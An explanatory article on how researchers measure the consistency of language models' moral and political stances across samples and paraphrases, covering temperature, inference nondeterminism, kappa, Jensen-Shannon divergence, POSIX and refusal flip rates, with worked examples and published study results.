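# Measuring how consistent a language model's values are across samples and prompts

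## What is measured and where the variation comes from

Value consistency is the degree to which a language model takes the same position each time it is asked the same moral or political question. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers in separate conversations. Rewording the question can also change the answer. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this variation, often borrowing from psychology and survey science. Some metrics compare the answers to paraphrases of one question, some count how often a repeated question gets a new answer, and some estimate how similarly copies of the same model decide. Two metrics can rank models differently even when applied to the same answers.

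In this work, a model's "values" are only the stances it takes on items with no agreed right answer. An item is one question or scenario, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, and a stance is the position an answer takes (yes or no, comply or refuse), apart from its wording. This definition makes no claim about inner beliefs. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, asked a set of models about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, and explicitly left open whether the models are agents that believe anything. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, similarly advises that a stable pattern of answers supports a description of that pattern, but that a claim about psychological processes needs much more evidence.

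### Why consistency matters

An unstable answer is weak evidence of a value. Moore remarks in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) that when we call a person biased, we expect them to act similarly across many circumstances. One answer from a model doesn't justify that expectation. Lin cites earlier studies in which moral judgments shifted when the label on an option changed from "Case 1" to "(A)", and in which models endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". A researcher who tested only one of those two statements would have concluded that the model had that trait.

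Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value. A model that answered yes to everything would never change its answer, but its answers would carry no information about any particular question. Real models sometimes come close to this. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examines an effect that Cheung, Maier and Lieder had documented a year earlier. When asked in separate conversations whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes the action, a model too often answers yes both times or no both times. Its answers are also stable when the researcher repeats each question, so a test based only on repetition would count the model as consistent. Even a model whose stance stays the same under every rewording may hold a bad position.

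Having values also requires less consistency than it might seem, since people can waver over euthanasia without lacking values. Moore told Stanford HAI that perfect consistency is often undesirable, because a model might do better to represent a range of views on a contested question. A model designed to do this would score as inconsistent, and the score would not show whether the spread of views was deliberate or the model had no settled stance.

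The other reason to measure consistency is that companies run many copies of one model, called instances, at once. If a thousand human clerks receive an unlawful order, some may refuse, which limits what the person giving it can do. A thousand instances might provide the same check, or they might all make the same decision. Experiments use a fresh sample, meaning one answer from a new conversation, to represent an instance. Huang points out that separate calls with no shared memory cannot coordinate, so if they agree across different wordings and rating scales, the agreement must come from a stable disposition in the model. By the same reasoning, a unanimous vote of a thousand instances may add little information to a single vote. High consistency is therefore evidence that a model has a value, but also that its copies do not decide independently.

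### The measuring chain

To compute any consistency score, a researcher chooses an item, writes one or more prompt variants of it, draws samples from the model for each variant, labels each sample's stance, and combines the labels into a single score. Variation can enter at each step, and readers can't tell from the score alone where it entered.

The choice of items affects how consistent a model appears. Moore and colleagues found chat models more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on euthanasia, so a test with only uncontroversial items would overstate a model's consistency. Huang observes that a test containing only questions on which a model strongly favors one answer would show almost no bias from question form, however susceptible the model was to it.

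A prompt variant is one way of putting the item to the model, such as a paraphrase, a translation, a different order of answer options, or a different answer format. Researchers have to check their assumption that all variants of an item mean the same thing. Moore and colleagues reviewed 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics by hand and removed three that subtly changed the meaning. In one case, the question in one version was whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and in the other it was whether offering one was the government's responsibility. If the variants are equivalent, a difference between their answer distributions is a wording effect.

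Wording effects in this broad sense include many that don't involve morally loaded words. In a yes/no question, each verdict is tied to an answer word and a printed position, and Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten models to separate their effects. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off, the contrast between "approve" and "oppose" versions of the same dilemmas was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. Of this, −0.70 came from a bias toward the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias toward whichever option was printed last. In a separate test with neutral labels, Huang found no clear preference for rejecting the proposals themselves.

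Format can cause even more variation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated how much each step contributes to the uncertainty of a benchmark's average score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, prompt wording accounted for 2.7 percent of that uncertainty. This estimate excluded one prompt variant that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Without that instruction, many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70 percent.

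### Temperature, and what remains at temperature 0

Several samples from one prompt variant usually differ among themselves. This is sampling noise, and the main control over it is temperature, the setting that governs how much chance enters the choice of each next token. The model computes a score z for every possible token, and the probability of token i at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

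Suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the same scores yield about 0.84, and at temperature 2 about 0.60. At temperature 0 the model takes the highest-scoring token, so the answer is always "yes", even though the underlying split is still 70 to 30. Messing argues more generally that temperature 0 hides a model's uncertainty without removing it.

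Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove wording effects either. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared models with French and Brazilian participants on political proposals and found that the models' preferences still depended on the position of the options at temperature 0. Temperature is also a poor guide to how much a model's stance will vary. Huang ran every model at temperature 1 and fitted a measure of decisiveness. It is the width of the zone in which a model hedges between yes and no as its own graded rating of the dilemma changes. The width ranged from 0.03, where the change between yes and no is almost abrupt, to 0.95.

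Even at temperature 0, a model can produce different responses to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

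The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size influences the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so the answer one user gets depends slightly on how busy the server is. When the team replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the deterministic setup was noticeably slower in a speed test. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed does not remove this variation, because the seed controls only the random draw, not the arithmetic. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that successive requests to a hosted model may also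 go to different machines, and it shows that GPT-4.1's token probabilities fluctuated over two weeks of identical one-letter prompts.

These rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing. They change the chosen token only when the top two scores are close, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise found the effect significant for token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. Value questions on which a model is close to evenly split between answers are therefore the most affected. In models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, a rounding difference in an early token can also grow into a different line of reasoning, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes.

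However, a model can change its wording without changing its stance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to small open models five times each at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 7B returned identical text all five times for only 17.6 percent of the requests, but the response's label (refuse, partly comply or comply) changed for only 9.2 percent.

### From answers to a score

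Some of those 81 changes came from errors in labeling the answers rather than from the model. The stance of a multiple-choice answer is easy to read off, but a free-text answer needs a judge, either a person or another model, to assign the stance, and judges make errors. In 154 cases Qwen gave exactly the same text all five times, yet Larsen's judge, a language model, labeled the identical texts differently in nine of them. The judge accounts for at least nine of the 81 changes, and possibly more, since this check only works where the texts match.

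How much the judge matters depends on what it has to decide. Huang had models state in their own words what they would do in a dilemma, and two judges from different model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers. The judges never assigned opposite stances; all 159 disagreements were about whether the answer took a stance at all. Messing had judges do a harder task, deciding whether a response to a hazardous request was safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the uncertainty in the average score, against less than 0.5 percent for prompt wording. Neither set of proportions may hold for value questions in general, because the answers include both plain statements such as "I would pull the lever" and hedged refusals, whose adequacy is harder to judge. Judge error can also bias a consistency score as well as make it noisier.

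The last step turns the labels into a number. The simplest aggregate is the modal share, the fraction of samples that take the most common stance. Another is Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty and which several consistency metrics use as a building block. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

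H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty in a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because the outcome is certain. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one that lands heads 70 percent of the time has 0.88 bits, still close to a fair coin. For a model, the possible outcomes are stances instead of heads and tails. An entropy of 0 means that every sample takes the same stance. The maximum is 1 bit with two possible stances and about 1.58 bits with three, such as yes, no and undecided.

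### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows what an aggregate can conceal. The item is whether a clerk should carry out an order of doubtful legality. A researcher writes four paraphrases and draws five samples for each from two models, W and S, with the following numbers of yes answers:

| | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
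| Model W | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 14 of 20 |
| Model S | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 20 |

Both models answer yes in 14 of 20 samples. Each has a pooled modal share of 0.7 and a pooled entropy of 0.88 bits, so we can't tell the models apart from these figures.

But W's answers vary with wording, while S's vary with sampling. W's answers are nearly unanimous within each paraphrase, but they switch from yes to no on the fourth. This is unlikely to be chance, because if W had a 0.7 probability of yes under that wording, five noes in a row would occur about once in 400 attempts. The counts for S look like tosses of the same 70/30 coin, and the paraphrase seems to make no difference. W's figure of 0.7 also depends partly on which paraphrases the researcher chose. Another one like the fourth would have lowered it, while S's figure would probably have stayed near 0.7.

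The test's settings can hide one kind of inconsistency while showing the other. If the counts reflect the models' real probabilities and the answer is a single token, then at temperature 0 model S would answer yes to all four paraphrases and look perfectly consistent, while W would still change its answer on the fourth. If a researcher instead repeated only the first paraphrase at temperature 1, W would look steady and S erratic. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains, in discussing model judges, that repeating a fixed prompt measures sampling noise but not the effect of phrasing.

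Neither W nor S responds consistently to doubtful orders, but the difference between them matters when many instances receive the same order. Judging by the sample, nearly all of a thousand instances of W would carry out the order if sent the first paraphrase, and nearly all would refuse if sent the fourth, so whoever words the order can determine the outcome. With S, roughly 700 of a thousand instances would comply and 300 would refuse under any of the four wordings. Which metrics distinguish W from S, and for what purposes does the difference matter?

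## Agreement between answers to paraphrased questions

The simplest way to compare models such as W and S is to take one answer for each paraphrase, usually the majority answer among its samples, and count how many of those answers match. W's majority answers to the four paraphrases are yes, yes, yes and no, so three of the four match. S's majority answer is yes for all four.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports the share of wordings that produce the most common judgment, using five wordings of a request to judge people's behavior in online posts. In most cases, four of the five wordings led to the same judgment. Some agreement is expected by chance. If a model has only two possible answers, at least three of five must match, and choosing each answer by a fair coin toss would produce an average share of 69 percent.

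Pairwise agreement has a lower starting point. It is the proportion of all possible pairs of paraphrases that get the same answer. If nⱼ of the n paraphrases get stance j, it equals

Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1).

Four paraphrases form six pairs. For W, only the three pairs among the first three paraphrases agree, so W scores 3 of 6, while S scores 6 of 6. A model that chose each answer by coin toss would average one half.

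Pairwise agreement therefore reflects W's dependence on wording, but S scores perfectly even though 30 percent of its samples are "no". Taking the majority answer to each paraphrase removes that sampling noise. Drawing a single sample per paraphrase would include the noise but mix it with the effect of wording. At the rates in the table, W would then average about 0.47 and S about 0.57, and the two scores alone would not show that they have different causes.

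### Fleiss' kappa

A model can also score well on pairwise agreement just because it gives one answer to nearly everything. Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971 for groups of human raters, corrects for this. In a consistency test, each paraphrase takes the place of a rater and each item is a thing to rate. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

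κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P̄ is the pairwise agreement averaged over all items. Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each answer were a random draw from the pool of all the model's answers. We calculate it by squaring each stance's share of the pool and adding the squares. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce.

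Kappa only makes sense over many items. With a single item, the pool contains only the answers being tested, so the formula gives −1/3 for W, as it would for any four answers that aren't unanimous, and 0/0 for S.

Even with many items, kappa can mislead when almost all answers are alike. Suppose two models each answer 100 items in two paraphrases, and each changes its answer on ten of them:

| | Yes to both | No to both | Different answers | Agreement | Pₑ | Kappa |
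|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with mostly yes answers | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Model with balanced answers | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Both models give matching answers to reworded questions equally often, but the first has a kappa slightly below zero and the second has a high one. The first model answers yes 95 percent of the time, so two answers drawn at random from its answers would match 90.5 percent of the time, and its actual agreement is slightly lower.

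Real data show the same effect. In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), agreement on whether a paper's data repository was available was 91.6 percent, with a kappa of 0.36. Agreement on whether the paper cited its data was only 68.7 percent, but the kappa was 0.49. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on all 14 models, yet the reported kappa was 0.00. If all 14 models got the same score, the formula gives 0/0, so the zero is presumably a convention. But lopsided answers don't always produce a low kappa. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, three judges assigned one error category in only 4.7 percent of judgments and still reached a kappa of 0.88, because they mostly assigned it to the same cases.

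*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarizes a dispute among statisticians over whether the low values are a defect. Kilem Gwet objects that Pₑ treats every rating as a guess, which he considers an unacceptable premise. He proposed an alternative coefficient, AC1, that stays high in such cases. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the items are all alike.

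For value questions, I think both sides have a point, but about different questions. The model in the table that mostly answers yes is stable, and its kappa of −0.05 would be a bad description of how often rewording changes its answer. But its answers give no evidence that it distinguishes between items, and a kappa near zero indicates this. Kappa also depends on the choice of items, since adding questions to which the model firmly answers no would raise it without any change in the model. Kappa is hard to interpret unless the raw agreement is reported with it.

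### The multilingual trolley test

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two people or groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. The main study covered 19 models and 107 languages. For the paraphrase test, the team rewrote each prompt in five ways and ran Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B in 14 languages at temperature 0.

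At least four of the five paraphrases produced the same choice for 75.9 percent of samples, compared with 37.5 percent expected from coin tosses. A sample here is one dilemma in one language. Pairwise agreement was 81 percent, and the average kappa was 0.56, which counts as moderate by a common convention. The larger model was more consistent than the smaller one.

If every answer chose one of the two groups, 75.9 percent and 81 percent together imply that all five paraphrases agreed on about 65 percent of samples, split four to one on about 11 percent, and split three to two on 24 percent. Coin tosses also split three to two about twice as often as four to one. So rewording seems to make no difference to roughly three fifths of the samples, and the answers to the rest seem close to arbitrary. This is only an inference from averages over two models and 14 languages.

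Kappa is useful for comparing this test with others that have more answer options. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge personal conflicts with five possible verdicts, such as "self at fault" or "no one at fault". They also changed the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict. Verdicts under the two structured sets of instructions agreed 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent in the trolley test, but kappa was almost the same at 0.55. Chance agreement was about 28 percent, compared with about 57 percent for the trolley choices, because there were more verdicts to choose from and the sample balanced the main ones.

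### Jensen-Shannon divergence

All of these metrics need a definite answer for each paraphrase. Suppose a model says yes with probability 0.95 under one wording and 0.55 under another. The majority answer is yes both times, so agreement is perfect, even though the model is almost undecided under the second wording. Comparing the probabilities directly would show the difference.

Jensen-Shannon divergence does this. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution P lies from a distribution Q by summing over the possible answers c:

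D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c).

This depends on which distribution comes first, and it is infinite if Q rules out an answer that P allows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P‖M) + ½ D_KL(Q‖M).

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answer distributions for two phrasings of a yes-or-no question is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if the model always answers yes to one phrasing and no to the other. If the probability of yes is 0.95 for one phrasing and 0.55 for the other, the divergence is 0.17 bits.

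With more than two paraphrases, we can average each answer distribution's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the mean distribution. Using the sample proportions in the table as probabilities, this gives 0.70 bits for W and 0.03 for S. This average is also one of the two parts into which pooled entropy can be split. The value for S is not evidence of a wording effect, because four batches of five tosses of the same 70/30 coin would give more than 0.1 bits on average by chance alone. Small samples therefore make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Researchers who can read the token probabilities directly don't have this problem.

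However, the divergence still doesn't measure S's noise, because it measures only how much the distributions differ from each other, not how spread out they are. If S's true probability of saying yes were 0.7 under every wording, it would score exactly 0, as would a model that always said yes. This limitation matters for the best-known study of value consistency.

### The ValueConsistency study

Moore and colleagues used GPT-4 to help build a dataset called ValueConsistency. GPT-4 generated controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, then questions about each topic, paraphrases of the questions, and translations. The dataset has 8,005 questions on 335 topics with the translations, and 3,793 questions on 180 topics without them.

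The study tested four kinds of consistency. Paraphrase consistency compares answers to different wordings of one question. Topic consistency compares answers to related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Use-case consistency compares a model's multiple-choice answer with the side it favors when asked to write arguments about the same question. Multilingual consistency compares answers to one question translated into different languages.

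For the multiple-choice questions, the team ran each prompt once at temperature 0 and recorded the probabilities of the option letters. They found the centroid, the distribution with the smallest average Jensen-Shannon divergence from all the answer distributions, and used the average distance from it as the inconsistency score. They preferred this to the entropy of the most likely answers because entropy doesn't reflect the model's confidence in each answer and falls slowly as agreement grows. If only one of nine answers differs, the entropy is still about half its maximum.

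With two stances, the score is at most about 0.46, which a model reaches if it is certain of yes half the time and certain of no the other half. The published formula, with natural logarithms, gives 0.216 for this case, and the square root of 0.216 is about 0.46. Taking the square root also gives the maximum of about 0.56 for three stances, so the reported scores appear to be square roots of divergences. If so, a score half as large means a divergence a quarter as large.

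The main comparison concerned controversial US topics in English. Moore and colleagues recruited 165 people, of whom 84 answered several questions on the same topics and 81 answered paraphrases of the same questions. The topic inconsistency scores were:

| | Mean | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| llama3 (70B chat model) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
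| llama3-base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

A base model is trained only to continue text, while a chat model is trained further to follow instructions and answer users. The chat model llama3 scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, and the human participants' scores were similarly uneven.

Someone who answers four of five questions in favor of a topic and one against it scores about 0.27 by the same calculation, so the human average of 0.29 corresponds to roughly one dissenting answer in five. Topic inconsistency partly reflects how the questions relate to each other, so a dissenting answer need not be a contradiction. For example, one euthanasia question is whether it should be legal, and another is whether people could misuse it if it were. Someone can coherently answer yes to both, but this counts as one answer in favor and one against. The questions on women's rights, such as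 whether women should receive equal pay for equal work, leave less room for such combinations.

The comparison with people is also uneven because participants could only answer yes or no, whereas the models' scores come from probabilities. A model's score would change only slightly if it moved from 60 to 40 percent yes, but a person who felt the same shift might switch answers, which would count as a full change. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimate human inconsistency for this reason. When they used entropy, which treats models and people alike, the gap between them shrank.

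Chat models varied widely in how much more consistent they were on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Llama3 was more than twice as consistent, while gpt-4o was only about 17 percent more consistent. Most models were somewhat less consistent when writing arguments than when choosing options. The paraphrases in other languages were less reliable than the hand-checked English ones. Annotators judged that only 69 percent of the German, Chinese and Japanese sets contained questions that all asked the same thing, so some inconsistency in those languages may come from real differences in meaning.

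### Are base models consistent or indifferent?

Surprisingly, base models were more consistent than the chat models built on them. llama3-base had a lower topic score than llama3, and its scores varied little from topic to topic. The pattern also held across paraphrases for most models, but the paper is unclear about llama3. One sentence describes it as about 33 percent less consistent than its base model, while a figure caption lists it as the exception.

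The base models may have scored as consistent only because they favored neither answer. A model that gave yes and no a probability of 0.5 each on every question would have zero divergence and so count as perfectly consistent. Moore and colleagues mention this property in a footnote as an advantage of using probabilities, which let them distinguish a model that always gives both answers equal credence from one that is certain of opposite answers at different times. But it also means that a low divergence score can indicate either a firm stance or none.

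A model can benefit from this scoring without being at exactly 50/50. If it gave yes a probability of 67 percent on half the questions about a topic and 33 percent on the other half, its score would be about 0.12, the same as llama3-base's average. But yes would be its more likely answer on half the questions and no on the other half, so if the researchers had recorded only a yes or no, as they did for people, it would have scored the maximum of 0.46.

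The paper's published results don't rule this out. The models put most of their probability on the option letters, so they were at least answering in the right format, but that total doesn't show how evenly they divided the probability between the letters. The charts of average support for a topic cover the topics on which models disagreed most, so they don't show how decided the base models were overall. The narrow range of llama3-base's scores would fit either indifference, since a model without preferences has no reason to be more consistent on one topic than on another, or mild but stable preferences.

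The prompts also differed. Base models needed an example question and answer to respond properly, and the example answer was always yes. A base model that copied this yes would look consistent across paraphrases whatever the question. Yes means support for the topic in about 70 percent of the dataset's questions.

Later studies make indifference plausible but don't confirm it. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared how base models and their instruction-tuned versions choose one of 30 numbers. Several base models gave the numbers nearly equal probabilities. In one pair, the base model gave its most likely number a probability of 0.178, while the tuned model gave a different number a probability of 0.993. Choosing a number isn't a value judgment, and an even spread is a sensible response to the task, so the result shows only that tuning can strongly concentrate a model's answers.

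Rewording a question adds less variation when the answers already vary widely, which might partly explain why spread-out answers look stable across paraphrases. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared 200 answers to one fixed survey prompt with 200 answers to a mix of ten paraphrases. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named its top policy priority, the paraphrases raised the entropy of its answers from 3.0 to 6.0 bits. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers about the most important problem already had an entropy of 6.9 bits under the fixed prompt, and the paraphrases didn't increase it.

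A political test can similarly make a model look moderate when it is hardly responding to the questions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test in 300 configurations of language, wording and format. They rotated the answer options so that a model that guessed, or always took the first option, would average out at the center of the compass. The smallest models landed near the center, but the researchers warn against reading this as moderate politics, because these models may hardly have responded to the content.

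To claim that base models have more consistent values, a study would need to report both how strongly each model favored one answer over the others and how little its answers changed across paraphrases. Moore and colleagues' finding supports only the claim that base models' answers changed less.

### POSIX

Another approach is to ask how much a change of prompt affects the probability of a particular response. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, based their prompt sensitivity index on this idea. For N prompts x₁ to x_N with the same intent, the model writes one response to each, y₁ to y_N. The index then takes every response and compares its probability under its own prompt with its probability under each of the others:

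ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|.

Lⱼ is the length of response yⱼ in tokens. Dividing by this length keeps long responses from dominating, and the absolute value keeps increases and decreases from canceling out. A model's POSIX score is the average of ψ over all the prompt sets in a dataset.

In the earlier example, a model says yes with probability 0.95 under one wording and 0.55 under the other. If it answers with the single token "yes" both times, ψ is log(0.95/0.55), or about 0.55. A model can therefore score as sensitive to the prompt even when its answers are identical. Chatterjee and colleagues designed the index to rise when there are more distinct responses, when they are more evenly spread, when their meanings differ more, or when the model's confidence in the same response varies.

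The tests covered eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using MMLU and Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. On multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt's template had the largest effect. Llama 3 8B's sensitivity score was 1.11 for template changes and 0.11 for paraphrases. On open-ended tasks, paraphrasing generally had the largest effect. Instruction tuning didn't reliably reduce sensitivity, and for OLMo 7B it raised the multiple-choice paraphrase score from 0.19 to 0.83. Adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always reduced sensitivity.

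These tasks mostly test knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, and POSIX has drawbacks as a measure of value consistency. It requires the probability of a given response under a new prompt, which companies don't always make available. It also depends on the exact wording of responses. As Chatterjee and colleagues point out, two responses can mean the same thing in very different words, and each may then be improbable under the other's prompt. A model that refuses an order in different words each time could score as highly sensitive even though its stance never changed. And like Jensen-Shannon divergence, the index is zero for a model that splits its answers 50/50 under every wording of the question.

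### Measurements on newer models

The 2024 studies tested models that companies have since replaced several times. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews studies of political and survey questions, most of them also from 2024. In one of these, by Haller and colleagues, some paraphrases of Political Compass statements reversed a model's decision. Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) used questions from the World Values Survey and found that larger models were generally more consistent, but that all the models were sensitive to paraphrasing and to the order of the answer options.

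In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models released up to April 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine scenarios, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Qwen3.5-397B did so on all ten in both modes. These rates are higher than the 81 percent in the trolley test, but the sample is small. A model that agreed on only 80 percent of pairs in general would still agree on nine or ten in more than a third of such tests.

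A larger experiment shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as a paraphrase. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and edited them in ways that should not affect a model's verdict. Removing a sentence or altering a trivial detail changed the verdict in 7.5 percent of cases. Sampling noise could account for most of these changes, because GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13 percent of the unedited conflicts across repeated runs at temperature 0.4. Retelling the story from a different point of view, or without the forum's vocabulary, changed 24.3 percent of verdicts.

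Two reviewers checked 100 edited stories and found that all preserved the core conflict. It is still debatable whether the retold stories are equivalent, because a reader may reasonably trust a narrator's account of their own quarrel less than a neutral description. If so, some of the 24.3 percent is an appropriate response to different evidence. I would still count most of it as a wording effect, because the facts of each conflict stayed the same. But a benchmark that included such retellings would show much lower consistency than one limited to small edits.

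A model's score on a value combines many answers, so it can stay nearly the same across paraphrased instructions even when individual answers change. For example, a change from yes to no on one scenario can offset a change from no to yes on another. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of its instructions and measured how much each model's score on each value varied among them, relative to the average score. The variation was 9.3 percent for a questionnaire in which models describe their own values and 2.5 percent for decisions in concrete scenarios. This suggests that decisions are steadier than self-descriptions, though decisions on individual scenarios could be considerably less consistent than the 2.5 percent figure suggests.

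Some researchers use paraphrase agreement to decide which answers to keep. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed nine models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. They asked about each post in five multiple-choice prompts, worded in terms of alignment, favorability, compatibility, agreement and support. They accepted a stance only if at least four of the five answers matched and none took the opposite side. This rule treats a change from support to opposition as worse than a change from support to neutral, whereas plain pairwise agreement counts the two equally. The researchers then compared the result with two free-text replies and dropped the post for that model if the stances conflicted.

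The filter keeps unstable answers out of a model's political profile, but the profile then describes only the posts on which the model was consistent. The multiple-choice part of the filter also detects only differences between prompts, not between samples of the same prompt, because all five prompts ran at temperature 0. A model like S would pass that part on every post, and the 30 percent of its samples that give the other answer would never appear in the data.

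## Repeating the same prompt: flip rates and test-retest reliability

Only repeating a prompt reveals the inconsistency of a model like S. The simplest measure is the within-prompt modal share, which is the modal share for each prompt variant, averaged over an item's variants. W's four paraphrases have modal shares of 1, 1, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.95. S's have modal shares of 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.70. The measure therefore separates two models that had the same pooled modal share. But it gives W a nearly perfect score even though W's answer changes on the fourth paraphrase, because all of W's samples for that paraphrase give the same opposite answer.

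Many studies report a flip rate instead, which is the fraction of items on which at least one sample takes a different stance from the others. A flip rate is easy to explain, but it depends on how many samples the researcher draws. If there are two possible stances and the model takes one of them with probability p, the chance that n samples include both is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model refuses a certain request 95 percent of the time, two samples will disagree in about 10 percent of tests. Five samples will include at least one disagreement, or flip, in 23 percent of tests, 20 samples in 64 percent, and 100 samples almost always. A flip rate therefore means little unless the study also gives the number of samples. In a flip rate, a request that the model refuses 19 times out of 20 also counts the same as one that it refuses 10 times out of 20.

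The modal share depends less on the number of samples. For the request in this example, it averages 0.95 with either five or 20 samples. Small samples do inflate it for evenly divided items. When answers split 50/50, it averages 0.69 with five samples and 0.59 with 20. The chance that two randomly chosen samples disagree, 2p(1 − p), does not have this bias, but few studies of refusals report it.

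### Flip rates for refusals

Larsen measured flips and modal shares on harmful requests, where a model's stance is whether it refuses, partly complies or complies. The study appeared in December 2025 and was revised in October 2026. Larsen gave four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled all 70,080 responses.

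Larsen's main metric is the Safety Stability Index. If n_c of a request's N responses get label c, the index is

SSI = max_c(n_c) / N.

This is the modal share, except that the samples come from several temperatures. A request counts as unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses share a label. The results were:

| | Requests that flip at temperature 0 (5 samples) | Requests that flip at temperature 1 (5 samples) | Requests that flip across all 20 settings | Unstable requests |
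|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 11.8% |

Between 18 and 28 percent of requests flipped, depending on the model. For every model, more than half of the requests that flipped still got the same label at least 16 times out of 20. The rates across all settings are higher than the rates at a single temperature partly because they use four times as many samples.

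Temperature changes the ranking of the models as well as their flip rates. Llama 3.1 8B was almost as stable as Gemma at temperature 0 but the least stable of the four at temperature 1, while Qwen 3 8B rose from last to second. A benchmark run at only one temperature would therefore give a ranking that doesn't hold at another.

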